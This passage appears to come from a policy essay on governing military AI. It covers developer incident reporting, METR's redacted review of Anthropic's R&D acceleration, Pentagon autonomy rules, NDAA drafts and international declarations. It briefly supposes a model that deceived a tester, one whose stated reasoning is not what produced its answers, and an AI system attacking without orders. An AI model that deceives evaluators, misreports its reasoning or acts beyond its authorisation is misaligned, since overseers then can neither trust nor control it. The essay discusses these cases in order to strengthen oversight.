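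Under the June bill, a developer would send its first report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael, who holds that post, had already held it against Anthropic that one of its executives asked about an operation. Another developer might therefore hesitate to tell his office that its newest model had deceived a tester. The bill would require guidance to "support good-faith compliance", but its reporting section does not prohibit using a report against the company that submits it.

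American aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Pilots report near misses to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and the regulator generally does not penalise accidental violations reported this way. Congress could likewise have developers report to an office that negotiates no contracts, and bar the Pentagon from excluding a developer for reporting a fault promptly. The Pentagon would still need to be free to drop a model because of the fault itself.

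The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* makes a narrower proposal, to create a Pentagon programme that would track and repair AI incidents and vulnerabilities. This would help soldiers who run into a fault that another unit has already found.

### What redaction costs the reader

In a civilian case from November 2026, an outside reviewer saw evidence that the public could not. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR internal data and kept the right to redact anything not already public. METR kept the right to disclose when Anthropic had made redactions and whether the study's findings depended on the redacted material.

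In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. These findings depended heavily on confidential evidence, and METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

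A reader still gets the conclusion, the reason for the gaps and a rough idea of their size, but can't use the hidden evidence to challenge the conclusion. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers were very unsure how to combine them. Another expert who saw it might have reached a lower or higher figure. The public most needs a second opinion when evidence is ambiguous, and redaction prevents one. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on four developers, says that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing, except where it notes otherwise, so a reader can rely on its reasoning far more.

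Private access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. The public version of its August risk report said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator. The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left out most of the doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning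 threshold.

A British parliamentary committee then asked to see the full assessment. On December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on commercial grounds but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He argued that a reason not to publish information doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a private copy by December 11.

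Byrne's distinction is sound, but he did not say how the committee would guard its copy of the report. Members or their staff could leak it, and a leaked training method cannot be made secret again. A stricter arrangement would let a few members read the report in a supervised room without taking copies.

### Designs for confidential disclosure

METR's handling of confidential information suggests how a cleared evaluator could operate. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps some of its own staff from seeing the material. A military version would add security clearances, approved buildings and criminal penalties for leaks. The Pentagon already clears contractors' engineers to work on these systems, so it could clear evaluators to examine them.

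An evaluator should also see the public text before it is published. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts. For a later review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that are missing from the public version. An evaluator who has read both versions can say whether the public one is misleading without revealing secrets.

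These arrangements depended on the developer's consent, so a company that disliked a review could decline the next one. The Pentagon could likewise stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it disliked. To prevent this, a statute or contract would have to give the evaluator a right of access that neither the company nor the Pentagon could withdraw after a bad result, and funding that depends on neither. The Pentagon's own test office has better legal protection than an outside evaluator working by invitation, but it would need more staff.

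The best existing format for reporting to Congress is an unclassified report with a classified annex, which is what Jackson's amendment prescribes. Officials need a reason for anything they move into the annex, whereas a wholly classified report withholds the harmless material along with the dangerous. Some committee staff would need enough technical training to question what they read, since members will learn little from 50 pages of test results without help.

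The public could get a short summary. In the painted-truck case, the Pentagon might announce that it had suspended a model from target selection because of a repeatable error, and that a named office had confirmed the repair. It would add that it was withholding the nature of the error because an enemy could exploit it. The evaluator would then state separately whether it agreed with that reason, and whether anything withheld would change a reader's view of the danger. If even the suspension were sensitive during a war, officials could publish the notice after a fixed delay, and the evaluator would track the date to make sure they did.

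A rule that only requires developers to regularly disclose the faults they find may discourage them from looking, since a company that runs no tests has nothing to report. The Pentagon can avoid this by also specifying which tests developers must run, and by letting the evaluator run some of them itself.

Most of the reporting required by both Senate bills goes from the developer to the government. But a developer that limits how its model is used also needs information from the government. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and OpenAI may see less than it claims. A developer could ask for a contract term requiring the Pentagon's inspector general to check the logs once a year and tell the company only whether anyone broke the limits and roughly how often. The company would learn nothing about any operation, and it would no longer have to question a contractor to find out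 whether the Pentagon was complying.

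## Limits set by legislatures and by agreements between states

A developer and the Pentagon can rewrite their contract whenever both want to. Public rules change more slowly and apply to every supplier, which is why Rozenshtein and others would rather have Congress set the limits on military AI. Most existing public rules concern weapons, and very few affect how a company trains a more general model.

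### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) relies on a reading of this phrase by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service. On that reading, a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but may then let it operate alone. For example, an officer who has studied a stretch of coast could release a drone to hunt radar stations there for two hours without approving individual strikes.

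The directive does not define how much judgment is appropriate, so senior officials decide weapon by weapon. Three of them must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They review it again before troops use it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. If the military need is urgent, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the requirements.

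Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Breaking Defense reported that he also said it does not cover science and technology research. According to Lawfare, even people inside the Pentagon have wrongly believed that the directive bans some weapons.

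Another gap concerns software that proposes targets for a person to approve, as Claude reportedly did in the war with Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike should count as a weapon system too. Otherwise, a drone may need two high-level reviews that are not required for a program that gives a pilot bombing targets.

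Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to report more about this process. Basumallik and colleagues list three requirements from successive defence acts: a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, yearly reports through 2029 on the weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys, and written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver and its expected length, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex. Committees can use these reports to check whether officials followed the procedure, but they learn much less from them about whether an approved weapon was safe.

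In June 2026 President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until the start of September, to update the directive, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. A companion framework barred the armed forces and intelligence agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained people overseeing it. A person also had to take part in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

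The word "solely" left agencies a lot of discretion. The office in the earlier example, which bought a city's location records to look for spies, could have said it was following an activist for security reasons rather than because of the activist's opinions. But because the list named particular practices, an inspector or a journalist could check an agency's conduct against it.

The 2024 memorandum also directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test some frontier models before release for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Developers took part voluntarily.

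None of this still applies, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. In place of the list, the new memorandum forbids agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities".

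The rule against unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance is already illegal. It rests on the claim that existing law is sufficient, despite the gap over purchased data. The civil liberties group EPIC said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Trump also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days. The annex could have restored some of the old prohibitions without the public knowing.

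The memorandum requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, though an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

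This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of its agreement, because a filter that blocks a soldier's request prevents a use, and withdrawing a hosted model disables it. The two are compatible only if the government approves the filters in advance or OpenAI's powers are weaker than it described. Three months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, Trump had turned the principle behind that exclusion into policy for every national security agency.

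The armed forces accept some safety conditions under the memorandum. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and "controllability" means that people can monitor and correct a system. But nobody outside the government can enforce these conditions, because the final section states that the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court.

### The Senate committee's draft of June 2026

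A statute would bind the Pentagon more firmly. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set policy for the armed forces. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and AI into its draft for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association traces most of the wording to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and says the draft also includes substantial parts of a bill by Mark Kelly of Arizona. The Republican majority accepted the rules into the base text. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, took that as a sign of real agreement between the parties. She told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that a controversial provision would not have got that far.

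The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would need to have a fail-safe that returns it to manual control and give operators enough data to monitor it. The Pentagon would keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Its operational test office, which faces the deep budget cut described earlier, would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A repository would hold reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

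The strike on an Iranian school on the first day of the war shows why the records might matter. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) quotes the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blamed an out-of-date database. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016, but according to Baker the Maven system still treated it as part of the compound. If so, a person relying on the system's information would have had no reason to reject the target. A record of the data could have shown investigators that it was ten years old. Recording a frontier model's "logic" is harder, because its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

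The draft prohibits any use of AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not cover AI that helps choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. It also does not cover the warning systems and advice a president would rely on, and bad advice is a more likely danger than AI making the decision itself.

Accounts of the draft's surveillance provisions differ in emphasis. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association calls its protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. A ban as broad as the one Bloomberg Law describes would stop counterintelligence officers from using AI to follow a foreign agent in Virginia, so the effect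 would depend heavily on any exceptions.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the human-responsibility provision would effectively override Trump's order to revise the directive. A statute outranks a presidential memorandum, but the draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon could loosen its view of what is appropriate without breaking the law. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the draft never mentions the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 to 9, and Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the war in Iran.

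The House version gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and left most of the detail to the department, but it would have required procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House version would also have extended the rules to AI that supports operational planning, develops targets or recommends attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change", since the Pentagon had used such systems heavily to plan strikes on Iran.

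### The bills by Slotkin, Schiff and Kelly

Slotkin introduced her AI Guardrails Act on March 17, three weeks after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. It covers both of Anthropic's limits and adds a third, on nuclear launch. Her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), argues that some command decisions are too risky and consequential for machines, however good they become. That position is firmer than Amodei's, who objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he considered them unreliable.

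The bill's wording is looser than the summary. According to Responsible Statecraft, the bill forbids killing with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which is close to what the directive already requires. It also forbids using AI to spy on "individuals or groups in the United States" without a legal reason. Protecting groups as well as individuals would help the activist's organisation in the location-data example. But if the government can lawfully buy the records, its lawyers may argue that it already has a legal reason.

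The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Adam Schiff of California, covers weapons in much more detail. It would apply even to weapon systems whose AI only ranks or recommends targets. A named commander would be responsible for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI had contributed. Each system would have to stay within a set time, area and list of targets, and stop operating if it could not stay within them.

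Schiff would also bar a drone that had lost contact with its operator from looking for new targets, though it could still attack one the operator had already selected. Armies want autonomous drones partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely controlled one, so this rule would take away much of their military value. An army facing an enemy with no such rule would object strongly. An advantage of the rule is that engineers can test it before the drone enters service.

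A weapon would need a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings made it materially different from the approved version. This requirement would conflict with Hegseth's wish to install new models within 30 days of release. Schiff, like the directive, exempts most supervised defences against incoming missiles, but not when the defended zone includes a densely populated area. The exemption partly addresses the concern that a ship's crew might die while waiting for permission to fire.

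The bill's weak point is its choice of commander. It requires the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. In a large campaign, that officer could be a general responsible for hundreds of strikes a day, who could examine no more than a few of them.

Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) focuses on human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons, which made it easier to include in the committee's draft than a bill about spying. Axios reported in *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) that Schiff had meant to cover both weapons and spying. Congress thus moved further on weapons than on surveillance, although surveillance has the greater need for a statute because commanders already have their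 own reasons to demand reliable weapons.

### The final text of December 2026

In late October, Allison McManus of the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to include strong limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). The House Armed Services Committee released that bill on December 8, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026).

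It is not yet clear which of the Senate committee's AI rules survived. The research provisions of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) include a trial of automated tools to secure data in AI systems, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, and a section on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports. Their headings show no limits on autonomous killing, surveillance or nuclear launch, but Congress usually puts such rules in other parts of a defence act. It placed the notice of waivers, for instance, among the general provisions of the previous act.

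### What Congress has asked about general AI

All these bills regulate what the Pentagon does with AI. The defence act for fiscal 2026 went a little further by telling senior officials to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their steering committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The report must include a forecast of how AI might develop toward AGI, a policy for evaluating and governing systems that approach it, proposed safeguards to keep decisions under human control, and an assessment of whether rivals are pursuing AGI.

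The committee has no staff or budget of its own. It need only meet once every three months, so Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet three or four times before the report is due. It can advise the Pentagon on what to buy and how to use it, but it has no power over a developer's training runs.

The same act requires a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The method is due in June 2027 and the first full assessments in January 2028. By then, developers will have replaced today's models several times. The method covers "major" systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes systems still in research. It would therefore not cover a very capable model that 40 cyber specialists used in secret. The Pentagon would learn more about such a model under the October 2026 reporting bill, because the bill's threshold depends on the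 size of the developer's contracts rather than the number of users.

### Military exclusions in general AI laws

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most ambitious of the general laws on AI, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them.

The Act's preamble gives two reasons. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The first reason is legally strong, since the EU has only the powers its members have given it. The second would be more persuasive if states had agreed on rules for military AI, which they mostly have not.

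European Digital Rights and other civil liberties groups objected most to the exclusion for national security. A government could avoid the Act's limits on face recognition in public places, for example, by calling the system a security measure. The member states could answer that national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. But those protections work mainly after a violation, whereas the Act requires checks before a high-risk system goes into use.

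The Act still covers many frontier models because it excludes only AI used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe has duties under the Act even if armies also buy the model. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and fine the company. Because these duties begin during development, the Act does more about general AI than any of the military rules. But the exclusion would cover a version made only for armed forces, as Claude Gov was for American agencies, or a general AI that a defence ministry built for itself.

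The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence completely, because the Council's founding statute of 1949 puts defence outside its work. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, if those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Critics repeated their objection to the AI Act more forcefully, because this was the first binding treaty on AI and its subject was human rights.

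### Declarations and talks on military AI

The agreements that do deal with military AI are mostly political promises. They say almost nothing about building general AI.

| Agreement | What it covers | Legal force | How anyone could check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration of 2023 | Military uses of AI, including weapons and decision support | None | Only from what each state chooses to publish |
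| Summit declaration of 2026 | Responsible military use of AI | None | The same |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and attack targets alone | None unless states conclude a treaty | Very difficult, because autonomy lies in the software |
| US and Chinese statements of November 2026 | Military decisions in the American account, AI in general in the Chinese one | None | No common text to check against |

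The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states promise legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training against automation bias, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also promised human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 did not.

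Such a declaration can still be useful, because officials who have to report on their legal reviews must first set them up, and allied armies can learn from one another's tests. But it restrains only governments that already wanted to behave this way, and the Trump administration has since put more weight on speed in its policies.

Support among the strongest powers has fallen over a series of summits on responsible military AI. The United States and China both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States supported the closing document and China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles, and that the United States and China both declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told the agency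 that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but fear accepting limits that an adversary does not. If states will not sign principles that nobody enforces, they are unlikely to accept a pause in developing general AI on trust alone.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under a convention on inhumane conventional arms. Many favour a treaty that would ban weapons unable to comply with the law of war and set rules for human control over the rest. The talks proceed by consensus, so one state can block a result. The mandate of the expert group conducting them ran until a review conference in November 2026. The General Assembly does not require consensus, and in December 2024 it backed further talks by 166 votes to 3. Its vote does not bind anyone, and a treaty without the main military powers would leave out the armies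 most likely to use these weapons.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than one on missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update can remove the approval step overnight. States could keep tamper-proof records of who approved each attack and show them to investigators after a suspicious strike, but this would reveal a good deal about how they fight.

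The UN's division of work also leaves no particular body responsible for military uses of general-purpose AI. The talks on autonomous weapons cover only weapons. The scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025 can study the most capable models, but its mandate covers only non-military matters.

### The US-China statements of November 2026

Washington and Beijing reached one narrow understanding in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country lets the other inspect its nuclear command systems, so each has to take the other's word. The promise is still fairly credible because neither leader has much to gain from giving that decision to AI.

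Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without describing them. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the most definite account, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

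The Chinese phrase is the broadest. Taken at face value, it would apply to a company training general AI as well as to an army, and it would rule out building a system that nobody could control. But it contains no test of control and no duty to stop. Bessent's version applies only to military decisions, and an officer could satisfy it by approving a model's list of targets within seconds.

Two months earlier, the governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios in September 2026. The channel could be more useful than the November statements. If an AI system attacked a network or a ship without orders, a quick and believable explanation might stop the other side from treating the attack as deliberate. Each government would still decide for itself what to report.
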